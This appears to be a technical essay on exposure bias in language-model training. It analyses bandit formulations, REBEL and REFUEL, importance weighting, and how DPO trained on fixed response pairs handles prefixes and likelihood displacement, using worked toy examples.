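The idea came into language processing through machine translation. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) wanted a system to learn from users who could rate a translation but not write a correct one. They simulated the users by scoring each translation against a hidden reference. Their system chose among finished translations by reranking them, so calling each translation a single action was quite accurate.

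*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) extended the method to neural networks that write a translation word by word. In each round, the network received a French sentence, sampled an English translation, got a score for it and updated its parameters. Adapting a network trained on European Parliament proceedings in this way raised its BLEU score by 4.08 points on news commentary and 5.89 points on TED talks.

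Kreutzer and colleagues mention exposure bias as a weakness of ordinary training. Their method avoids it because it trains on translations produced by the current network, and counting each translation as one action makes no difference to whether the bias arises.

The word-by-word structure also caused trouble when they tried to learn from comparisons, which required a second, worse translation. Ideally, they would have reversed the network's ranking of whole translations and sampled from that. But they could only reverse its ranking of each next word, and choosing every word this way produced text that was neither fluent nor related to the source. They therefore chose just one word from the reversed ranking, at a random position, and sampled the others normally.

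*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) explains why the bandit formulation is valid for language models. Adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix, so the prompt and the tokens determine every intermediate state. The whole sequence can therefore count as a single "arm".

However, the number of arms grows exponentially with response length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses, and no learner could try more than a tiny share of them. A language model can still learn because responses share tokens and prefixes, and because the same parameters produce all of them, so training on one response changes the probabilities of many others.

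REBEL trains the policy on pairs of responses. One always comes from the current policy, while the other can come from the current policy or a fixed dataset. The bandit formulation is the same in both cases, but with a fixed dataset, half the responses may contain prefixes the model would rarely write.

### The action is still a sequence of tokens

Suppose the responses come from some source $\mu$, which could be a dataset, another model or the model being trained. Consider any loss that depends on the policy only through the probability of the whole response:

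$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\ell_{x,y}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Let $w(x,y)$ be the slope of $\ell_{x,y}$ at the current log-probability, that is, how fast the loss changes as the response becomes more probable. Treating the sampled responses as fixed data, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[w(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[w(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

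The second step only uses the fact that the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Now collect all the terms that have the same prefix $s$. Let $d_\mu(s)$ be the probability that a prompt from $D$ with a response from $\mu$ contains this prefix, and let $\bar w(s,a)$ be the average of $w$ over the responses in which token $a$ comes next. Then

$$\nabla L = \sum_{s} d_\mu(s)\sum_{a}\mu(a\mid s)\,\bar w(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

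If $\mu$ never produces a prefix $s$, then $d_\mu(s)$ is zero and the loss does not train the model on what to write after it. If $\mu$ rarely produces $s$, the loss gives it little weight, even if the model produces it often.

The same holds for losses that compare two responses, because each response contributes a sum of this form with its own weight. Swamy and colleagues describe DPO as a classifier of whole responses that adds up token log-probabilities.

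Teacher forcing also fits the formula, with $w$ always equal to $-1$, because its loss is $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for the whole response. One could therefore call it a bandit method in which the model learns to pick the same single action as the dataset. Teacher forcing still has exposure bias, so treating a response as one action does not remove it.

Whether exposure bias remains depends on who sampled the responses. Kreutzer and colleagues treated a translation as one action and sampled it from the current network, so the network generated the prefixes in training, as it does in use. Offline DPO also treats a response as one action, but its training prefixes come from a fixed dataset.

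Treating each token as a separate action doesn't remove exposure bias either. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that a policy over whole sentences "does not capture the autoregressive nature of LLMs", and gives each token its own reward. *From r to Q* (2024) relates DPO to a token-level decision problem. Working at the token level can help show which tokens deserve credit, but a fixed dataset contains the same prefixes whichever way the problem is written. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) adds that the preference labels still compare only complete responses in the token-level version.

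In *One Framework to Rule Them All*, Cai (2025) considers it more appropriate to treat all the tokens in a response as one action, because the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Cai is right about prompts, but within a response, each token does affect which prefix comes next.

Cai's derivation of the token-level gradient loses this effect. It leaves out the probability of reaching each prefix on the grounds that transitions in text are deterministic, but they are deterministic only once the model has chosen a token. If a model opens with "No" 70% of the time and "Yes" 30% of the time, the two resulting prefixes need weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Cai's final formula is correct for responses sampled from the current policy, since sampling restores these weights. But deterministic transitions don't justify Cai's conclusion that training doesn't need a constraint to keep the new policy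 close to the one that produced the data, or the suggestion that training might even use offline data alone.

### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, each either *a* or *b*. The training data contain only comparisons in which *aa* beats *ab*.

| Response | Reward | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 1 | Always chosen |
| *ab* | 0 | Always rejected |
| *ba* | 0.8 | Never |
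| *bb* | 0 | Never |

The model starts with *b* 10% of the time. Training teaches it to continue *a* with another *a*, but never shows it how to continue *b*. If it guesses evenly after *b*, its expected reward is

$$0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times(0.5\times 0.8 + 0.5\times 0) = 0.94$$

If the model always chose the best continuation after *b*, its expected reward would be $0.9 + 0.1\times 0.8 = 0.98$. If it never started with *b*, it would get 1. Of the 0.06 the model loses, 0.04 is therefore due to continuing badly after *b*, and only 0.02 to starting with *b*.

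More training on these comparisons wouldn't stop the model from starting with *b*. Both responses in a pair start with *a*, so the first token cancels out of the comparison:

$$\log\pi(aa)-\log\pi(ab) = \log\pi(a\mid a)-\log\pi(b\mid a)$$

If the four responses really were separate actions, each would have its own adjustable score, and raising one score would take probability from all the other responses. Training would keep raising the score of *aa*, so the probabilities of *ba* and *bb* would shrink towards zero and the expected reward would approach 1. A language model instead chooses the first token and then the second, and these comparisons affect only the second choice.

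Now suppose the model trains on its own samples with the true rewards. It initially writes *ba* and *bb* 5% of the time each. Since *ba* scores 0.8 and *bb* scores 0, the updates make the model more likely to continue *b* with *a*. They also make *b* less likely as a first token, because responses that start with *b* score only 0.4 on average at first. As *b* becomes rarer, the model trains on fewer continuations of it, but bad continuations also lower the average reward less.

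The benefit depends on knowing the rewards of the new samples. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, DPO has the same best policy as reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same preferences. The conditions include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy. In the example, comparisons of *aa* and *ab* alone provide no direct evidence on whether *ba* is better than *bb*, so with a reward model trained only on those comparisons, practice after *b* might not improve the policy.

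Bandit researchers would describe the missing *ba* and *bb* as a lack of coverage. Xiong and colleagues note that, to be sure of reaching the best policy, existing offline methods need a dataset that covers the whole space of prompts and responses. Such coverage is extremely hard to achieve because the space grows exponentially with length. The bandit formulation therefore has the same problem as the token-level one.

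### How shared parameters soften the problem

A neural network doesn't store separate probabilities for each prefix, so training after *a* also changes what it writes after *b*. In the example, it might learn the general rule "end with *a*". It would then continue *b* correctly without any training on that prefix, and its expected reward would be 0.98.

The same rule could also do harm. If the rewards of *ba* and *bb* were swapped, ending with *a* would be wrong after *b*, and the expected reward would be 0.90, below the 0.94 from guessing. The training data would be identical in both cases, so they would give no evidence about which rule is right.

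A model uses the same parameters for every prefix, so training on dataset responses can improve or worsen how it continues prefixes missing from the dataset. A model that learns correct grammar from these responses will probably also use it after its own mistakes. But if it learns to follow "Yes," with "9677 is prime" and does the same after "No,", it contradicts itself. Because a missing prefix may not lead to a bad continuation, the harm from the mismatch between dataset prefixes and the model's own has to be measured.

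### Reweighting responses from another source

In principle, a correction exists that makes dataset responses count as if the current policy had written them. Importance weighting multiplies each response's contribution by how much more likely it is under the policy than under its source:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[f(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[W(x,y)\,f(x,y)\big], \qquad W(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

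If 1% of the data began with *b* and the model began with it 10% of the time, the first token would multiply the weight of those few examples by 10. Reweighting can't help if no response in the data begins with *b*, because there are no examples to reweight. It also requires the source's probabilities, which nobody knows for text that people wrote.

Even when the source is a known model, the product of the token probability ratios can become very large or very small in long responses. If every token is 5% more likely under the policy than under the source, a 200-token response gets a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If every token is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few responses can therefore dominate an update while most have almost no influence.

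Ratios above and below 1 partly cancel, so most responses get less extreme weights than these. Suppose that each token's ratio is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The average weight is then exactly 1, but the average squared weight over 200 tokens is $1.04^{200}$, about 2,550. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 reweighted responses give only about as much information as four new ones. At 400 tokens, the average squared weight is about 6.5 million. *VESPO* (2026) states more generally that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with length, which makes the plain method impractical. But with ratios of 1.05 and 0.95, the average squared weight at 200 tokens would be only about 1.65, so the correction can work if the two models are very similar.

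Reinforcement learning systems often face a mild form of this problem because they reuse responses from a slightly older version of the policy. Their developers use simpler weights that vary less but leave part of the mismatch uncorrected. The table shows the weights for a 200-token response in which every token has a ratio of 1.05.

| Weight | At token 10 | At token 200 | What it leaves uncorrected |
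|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | The prefixes and the choice of token |
| Ratio of the current token | 1.05 | 1.05 | The prefixes |
| Product up to the current token | 1.63 | 17,293 | How the response continues afterwards |
| Product over the whole response | 17,293 | 17,293 | Nothing |
| Whole product, adjusted for length | 1.05 | 1.05 | Most of the difference in long responses |

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that the current token's ratio corrects the choice of token after each stored prefix, but the prefixes still occur as often as they did under the old policy. The remaining error grows with the difference between the policies, summed over the whole response. In the two-token example, the ratio would correct how often each token follows *b*, but not how often *b* comes first.

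*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes using the product of the importance ratios up to the current token. This corrects the prefix exactly and avoids the noise from later tokens, which helps most near the start of a response. Near the end, the product includes almost as many ratios as the full product. The reward also reflects how the old policy finished the response, which may differ from how the current policy would finish it.

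*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) takes the $T$-th root of the product of all the ratios, because otherwise a few tokens could change the weight dramatically. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that this makes the correction weaker as responses get longer. If every ratio is 1.05, the full weight is 2.65 for a 20-token response and 17,293 for a 200-token response, but taking the root reduces both to 1.05.

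Dropping the weights removes this source of noise. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the updates are then generally biased, because they average over the old policy's responses. This bias may be acceptable if the old policy is only a few updates behind. Accepting it is a much greater compromise when the dataset comes from another model. In that case, the simplest way to get the right prefixes is to sample new responses.

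### Conversations

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of the prefix for its next one. A common way to train on conversations is to treat everything before the final reply as one long prompt. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, point out that this creates a mismatch between training and use even if the model writes the final reply itself, because the earlier replies come from the dataset. The model therefore never learns to deal with a misunderstanding it caused two turns earlier.

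REBEL's reason for treating a response as a single arm also fails for a whole conversation. The next state depends on what the user writes, which the model can't determine, so the model can't choose the conversation in advance as a single action.

Their method, REFUEL, trains the model on conversations that it has taken part in itself:

1. The program picks a turn at random, and the current model talks to a user up to that point.
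2. The model writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$, to the same conversation $s$.
3. The program continues both versions to the end, with the current model writing all later replies.
4. A reward model scores the two complete conversations, giving $R$ and $R'$.
5. The update changes the probabilities of the two replies to match the difference in scores.

If $\pi_k$ is the current model and $\eta$ sets the size of the update, the new model minimises the average of

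$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_k(y\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_k(y'\mid s)}\right) - (R-R')\right)^2$$

This is REBEL's loss applied to one turn of a conversation. The score of a single conversation is a noisy measure of a reply's quality, because much of the score depends on what the user and the model write later. But a squared loss is smallest when the prediction equals the average, so over many conversations the model learns how much better one reply makes the rest of the conversation on average.

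The researchers also prove that if the average squared error of this prediction is $\epsilon$ on the model's own conversations, the trained model falls short of a better policy by at most an amount proportional to $H\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $H$ is the number of turns, plus a term that shrinks with more training rounds. The constant of proportionality depends on coverage, and is small only if the model in training already reaches the better policy's conversations and replies reasonably often.

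They tested REFUEL on Llama-3-8B-it, a small model from 2024, with the larger Llama-3.1-70B-it playing the user for up to five turns. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 500 test prompts. In every row, the model trained on replies it had sampled itself, so the rows in each pair differ in where the earlier turns came from.

| Method | Earlier turns | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
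|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the last reply | Dataset | 56.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 48.8% |
| DPO on the last reply | Current model | 56.8% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| REBEL on the last reply | Dataset | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| REBEL on the last reply | Current model | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| REBEL on any reply | Dataset | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
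| REFUEL (any reply) | Current model | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

At the first turn there are no earlier replies, and so no mismatch. If exposure bias is the problem, using the model's own earlier turns should help only from the second turn on, and by a growing amount. Training on the last reply showed this pattern. Averaged over DPO, REBEL and a third method, RLOO (a form of policy gradient), the effect was a loss of 2.1 percentage points at the first turn, then gains of 2.5, 3.0, 5.2 and 5.5 points. With 500 prompts, any single difference of two or three points could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is harder to explain that way.

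However, these gains may not come only from the model's own replies. The new conversations also used the same simulated user as the test, while those in the dataset had different user messages, so some of the improvement could come from the model getting used to that user.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem by taking the user's questions from the dataset, so they don't depend on the model's replies. Using the model's own earlier replies raised REBEL's win rate on the last reply from 79.6% to 80.2% on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and from 70.4% to 73.4% on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. RLOO improved by 0.5 and 3.0 points. REFUEL did best on both datasets, with 82.8% and 79.6%, but it also trains the model on replies at every turn.

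The effect may be small on Anthropic's dataset because the questions are written in advance and stay the same after a bad reply. A real user who gets a wrong answer might object or act on it, and the conversation would then move further from anything in the dataset.

Sampling the earlier turns isn't always necessary, since prefix replay worked well with the teacher's earlier steps. But prefix replay used the teacher's probabilities for every token, while REFUEL used only one score per complete conversation.

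## What DPO teaches a model from a fixed set of response pairs

DPO makes a chosen response more probable relative to a rejected one. From a fixed set of such pairs, a model can learn to avoid the mistakes in the rejected responses, but it may learn little about how to continue after making one. The loss also barely limits the probability of responses outside the data, and these can become most of what the model writes.

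### From the objective to the loss

DPO starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning from preferences, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For each prompt, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

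where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

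Suppose the reference policy answers "Yes" to the question about 9677 with probability 0.3 and "No" with probability 0.7, and the rewards are 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy says "Yes" 54% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$ it says "Yes" 76% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ almost always.

For a language model, nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that they didn't need it. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. They then put the policy in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$. Its implicit reward is

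$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the DPO loss is the usual loss for a reward model, with this implicit reward in it:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The DPO loss needs no sampling because it averages over the dataset, whereas the original objective averages over responses sampled from $\pi$.

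### The gradient, token by token

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, restate the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The factor with $\sigma$ sets how much each pair counts, and it starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.12 if the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

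Now suppose the two responses have their first $k$ tokens in common. The terms for those tokens cancel, as the first token did in the previous section's two-token example:

$$\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x) = \sum_{t>k}\nabla\log\pi(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t>k}\nabla\log\pi(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})$$

If the chosen response is "9677 is prime" and the rejected one is "9677 is divisible by 13", the shared words "9677 is" cancel in the loss. After them, DPO makes "prime" more probable and "divisible" less probable. It also makes "by" less probable after "9677 is divisible", and "13" less probable after "9677 is divisible by". "By" is a fine word to write after "divisible", but DPO raises or lowers the probability of every token after the split according to whether the whole response was chosen or rejected.

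DPO pushes unlikely tokens harder than likely ones. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit (the score that the model turns into a probability) is $1-p$, so a nearly certain token like "by" gets a weak push and an unlikely one gets almost the full push. The push therefore weakens as DPO raises a token's probability toward 1 but strengthens as DPO lowers a token's probability, and only the shrinking $\sigma$ factor slows the fall.

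### Why DPO might reduce exposure bias

The source of the prefixes DPO trains on can matter even if DPO and online reinforcement learning have the same best policy. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss can have many other optima, because it evaluates the policy only on responses in the data. According to Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, claims that the two methods are equivalent usually assume that the implicit reward is right for every prompt and every response. Supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the dataset.

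DPO also scores whole responses, but as the previous section showed, that doesn't change which prefixes the model trains on.

A better argument is that rejected responses can contain the model's own mistakes, which expert-written examples never do. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the first update of DPO has no exposure bias at all. The $\sigma$ factor is 0.5 for every pair, so the update follows

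$$-\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

which is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for winning a comparison and −1 for losing it, apart from the scale. The argument weakens as the model moves away from the reference policy, and it never holds for pairs from other models.

### Avoiding a mistake and recovering from it

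Suppose an expert wrote the chosen response, "Yes, 9677 is prime", and the model wrote the rejected one, which opens with "No" and then gives a false factor. DPO makes "Yes" more likely and "No" less likely as the first token, so the model learns to avoid the mistake. If the chance of opening with "No" falls from 70% to 7%, the harm from bad continuations falls by nine tenths, even if the continuations are as bad as before.

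But sometimes the model still says "No". Only the rejected response starts that way, so the training data contains an example of what not to write next but no example of what to write instead. Suppose the model has written "No, 9677 is divisible by", and the rejected response continues with 13. The table shows how one update of size 1 changes the logits for the next token.

| Next token | Before | After |
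|---|---|---|
| 13 | 50% | 32% |
| 7 | 30% | 43% |
| 11 | 19% | 24% |
| The start of a correction | 1% | 1.1% |

When training lowers the probability of 13, nearly all of that probability goes to other false factors. Each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. Tajwar and colleagues describe the same tendency for whole responses, where probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to whatever is already most likely under the model.

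The problem is worse when the rejected response corrects itself. If "No. Wait, 9677 is prime" is rejected in favor of "Yes, 9677 is prime", DPO makes "Wait" less probable after "No".

These are the effects of single responses, and they partly cancel at the start of training. If the rejected responses are plain samples from the model, training pushes 13 down half the time, 7 down 30% of the time, and so on. Since every continuation of "No" loses to the expert, the average update after "No" is zero, and the model learns not to say "No" without learning what should follow it. Once the model has moved away from the reference policy, the proportions of the fixed responses no longer match its probabilities, so the pushes stop cancelling and the shift in the table can begin.

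A model can more easily learn to recover from its mistakes when it generated both responses, because both will sometimes start with the same mistake. For example, when asked whether 9677 is prime, it might produce "No. Wait, 9677 is prime" and "No, 9677 = 13 × 745", with the first preferred. The probability of the shared "No" cancels in the DPO loss, so the pair trains the model to correct itself after the mistake.

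The model can learn some recovery even without such pairs. Suppose that after "No" it writes a false factor 90% of the time, and these responses win 20% of their comparisons. The other 10% of the time it writes a correction, and these responses win 40%. Both usually lose, so DPO usually pushes both down, but it pushes the false factors down harder. Since the probabilities after "No" must add up to 1, the first update makes the correction more probable.

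A fixed set of pairs teaches a model to recover from errors to the extent that some responses in the set recover from an error and are preferred for doing so. Pairs with expert-written chosen responses may contain almost no such cases.

This conclusion is deduced from the gradient, not found by experiment. It could be tested directly by cutting off the model's failed responses just after the mistake, having the model continue from there before and after DPO, and comparing any improvement with the fall in how often it makes the mistake. The result could differ from the deduction because the model uses the same parameters whether or not it has made a mistake. A model that learns from the chosen responses to check its arithmetic might also check it after a mistaken "No". But training on recorded corrections with Pair-SFT didn't make a model better at fixing its own mistakes, so recovery learned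 from a fixed dataset may not carry over to them.

### What the loss leaves free

The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen response has changed relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data compares two of them.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
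| B | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.977 |

Policy A gives the chosen response 3 times its reference probability and the rejected response 0.3 times. Policy B gives them 0.1 and 0.01 times their reference probabilities. The DPO loss on a pair depends on these figures only through their ratio, which is 10 for both policies, so both have a loss of 0.585 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Yet A writes the chosen response three times as often as the reference policy did, and B writes it a tenth as often. B is much worse than A if the unseen response is nonsense, but better than A if the unseen response is better than both of the others. The comparison contains no information about the quality of the unseen response.

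Kim and colleagues prove this in general. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any policy obtained by multiplying the probabilities of all the covered responses to a prompt by the same factor and distributing the remaining probability in any way among the other responses. In the example, the factor between A and B is 1/30. Real language models leave far more room for this, since a dataset may contain only two of the enormous number of possible responses to a prompt.

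This freedom matters for exposure bias because the policy determines which prefixes the model has to continue. The reference policy writes a response outside the pair half the time, and policy B does so 97.7% of the time. If a model hardly ever writes the dataset's responses, we can learn very little about its own outputs from a low loss on those responses.

If each response had its own adjustable score, a DPO update would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount, and leave the unseen one's unchanged. When the ratio reached 10, the probabilities would be about 0.52, 0.08 and 0.41. With a single pair, the chosen response could never lose probability, because no other score would go up. Training can end up near policy B only if training on one response also changes the scores of others, as it does in a language model.

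### Likelihood displacement

In practice, chosen responses often lose probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement when the log-probabilities of the chosen responses fall while the preference loss steadily decreases. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite. It found catastrophic cases even after training on a single prompt with one-token responses, so neither long responses nor conflicts between prompts are necessary.

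An example from Song and colleagues shows how shared parameters can cause this. Three responses start out equally likely and have the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). We can think of them as a curt reply, a polite reply and an effusive reply. A reply's score is a weighted sum of its features, so the polite reply always scores halfway between the other two.

The data compares only the curt reply with the polite one, which people prefer. The rewards are 1 for the curt reply, 5.5 for the polite one and 10 for the effusive one. (The published proof swaps the two feature weights, which would make the curt reply the best.) Given enough comparisons, the model learns that the polite reply is worth 4.5 more than the curt one, and it can represent this only by scoring the effusive reply another 4.5 higher. At $\beta = 1$, the model gives the effusive reply a probability of 98.9%, and the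 probability of the polite reply, which was the chosen response, falls from 33% to 1.1%.

Song and colleagues see this as good because the model has found the best response without seeing it in the data. In their simulation, the comparisons covered only 50 of 100 responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best unseen response while the probability of the preferred responses fell. But the generalisation was right only because the true rewards followed the features, which comparisons between curt and polite replies couldn't confirm.

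Tajwar and colleagues saw displacement with one language model but not another. When they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with simulated human preferences, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell throughout. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from various models, the probabilities of the chosen responses rose and those of the rejected ones fell. They suspect the results differ because UltraFeedback's pairs differ more in meaning, for example when a GPT-4 response is paired with one from GPT-3.5, and because the larger model has enough capacity to distinguish them. The model, its starting point and the data all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

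The amount of data may matter too. In a simplified problem, Tajwar and colleagues found that contrastive training raised the probability of the chosen responses when there were few prompts and lowered it when there were many. When it fell, the lost probability went to responses outside the data, which could be good or bad.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) also names similarity between the chosen and rejected responses as an important cause of displacement, which it reports on test data as well as in training. If so, reducing displacement may conflict with training on prefixes the model would write itself. Pairs from the reference policy have such prefixes, at least at first, but two samples from one model are likely to be similar. The probabilities of both responses fell in Tajwar and colleagues' AlpacaFarm setup, where the Pythia model wrote both. Pairs from two very different models might cause less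 displacement, but the trained model would rarely write their prefixes.

A falling probability for the chosen response isn't always a sign of failure, however. A long response has many near-copies with slightly different wording, and the model may be generating those instead. Researchers have to sample from the trained model and read or score the outputs to check, because the loss and the probabilities of the dataset's responses don't show what else the model generates.

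### The KL penalty only applies to the dataset's responses

The KL penalty in the original objective is an average over the policy's own responses, which DPO never samples. The DPO loss reduces this penalty to a comparison between the policy and the reference policy on responses in the dataset.

Song and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. They assume that the data comes from the reference policy and that the implicit reward's average squared error on it is at most $\epsilon$. Their example has three responses, and the reference policy never writes the third. Lowering the implicit rewards of the other two by $\sqrt\epsilon$ each, relative to the best policy, still meets the accuracy condition. But it multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-\sqrt\epsilon/\beta}$, and the lost probability has to go to the third response. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sqrt\epsilon = 0.01$, the third response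 gets a probability of 9.5%. Because the reference policy gives it zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

This shows that such a policy is possible, but not that DPO training would find it. It also requires a response with a reference probability of exactly zero, whereas a language model normally gives every token at least a small probability. In the earlier three-response example, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.40 for A and 0.59 for B, and neither value is large enough to raise much concern.

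For long responses, though, a finite KL divergence can still be very large. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 1%, the response has a log-probability of about −461. A policy that always wrote this response would have a KL divergence of about 461 from the reference model.

Online reinforcement learning limits the KL divergence from the reference policy much more tightly. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the policy that maximises the objective has a divergence of at most $2R/\beta$, which is 20 when $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The KL penalty works here because it applies to the responses the policy writes, so it compares the two policies after the model's own prefixes. If the trained model behaves strangely after a mistaken "No", the penalty pulls it back towards the reference policy at that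 point. DPO provides no such correction after prefixes missing from the data.

Because their limits differ, the two methods need different coverage. Song and colleagues' guarantee that DPO gets close to the best policy requires global coverage, meaning that no policy gives any response more than $C$ times its reference probability. The objective can then fall short by an amount of order $C\sqrt\epsilon$. If the condition covers every conceivable policy, the reference policy must give each response a probability of at least $1/C$. With the $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses from the previous section, $C$ would have to be at least $10^{47}$, which makes the guarantee useless. Online reinforcement learning needs the condition to hold only for policies within the KL limit.

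That weaker condition isn't easy to meet either. A policy with a KL divergence below 20 could produce a response half the time that the reference policy would produce about once in $10^{17}$ attempts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on KL divergence alone doesn't guarantee good performance.

Their comparison also depends on capping the rewards in reinforcement learning but not in DPO. Without a cap, a reward model could give the third response an unlimited score, and reinforcement learning would fail in the same way. They argue that the different treatment is justified because developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output, while there is no natural way to do this to an implicit reward. Their remedy, HyPO, uses new samples from the model to add the missing penalty to DPO.

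### The optimum as a ratio of chosen to rejected responses

The usual formula for DPO's optimum assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pan and colleagues derive one that doesn't. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses in the data and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and suppose the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. Then the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

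$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

DPO gives a response more weight if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gets $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times its reference weight before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. At $\beta = 1$, with rejected responses from the reference policy, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and the optimum is $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. DPO then has the same target as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

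Independence between the chosen and rejected responses is a strong assumption. Pairs are often made by sampling two responses and asking which is better, so the label depends on both. Suppose a source writes two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 4. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's optimum recovers the difference of 4, but the ratio formula gives only 2.1 because it ignores which response each one was paired with. The formula fits better when the chosen and rejected responses come from separate sources, such as an expert and the model.

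If a response appears in neither distribution, the ratio is 0/0 and the formula does not determine its probability, as in the three-response example. In real data, this is true of almost every response, including most of those the model will write.

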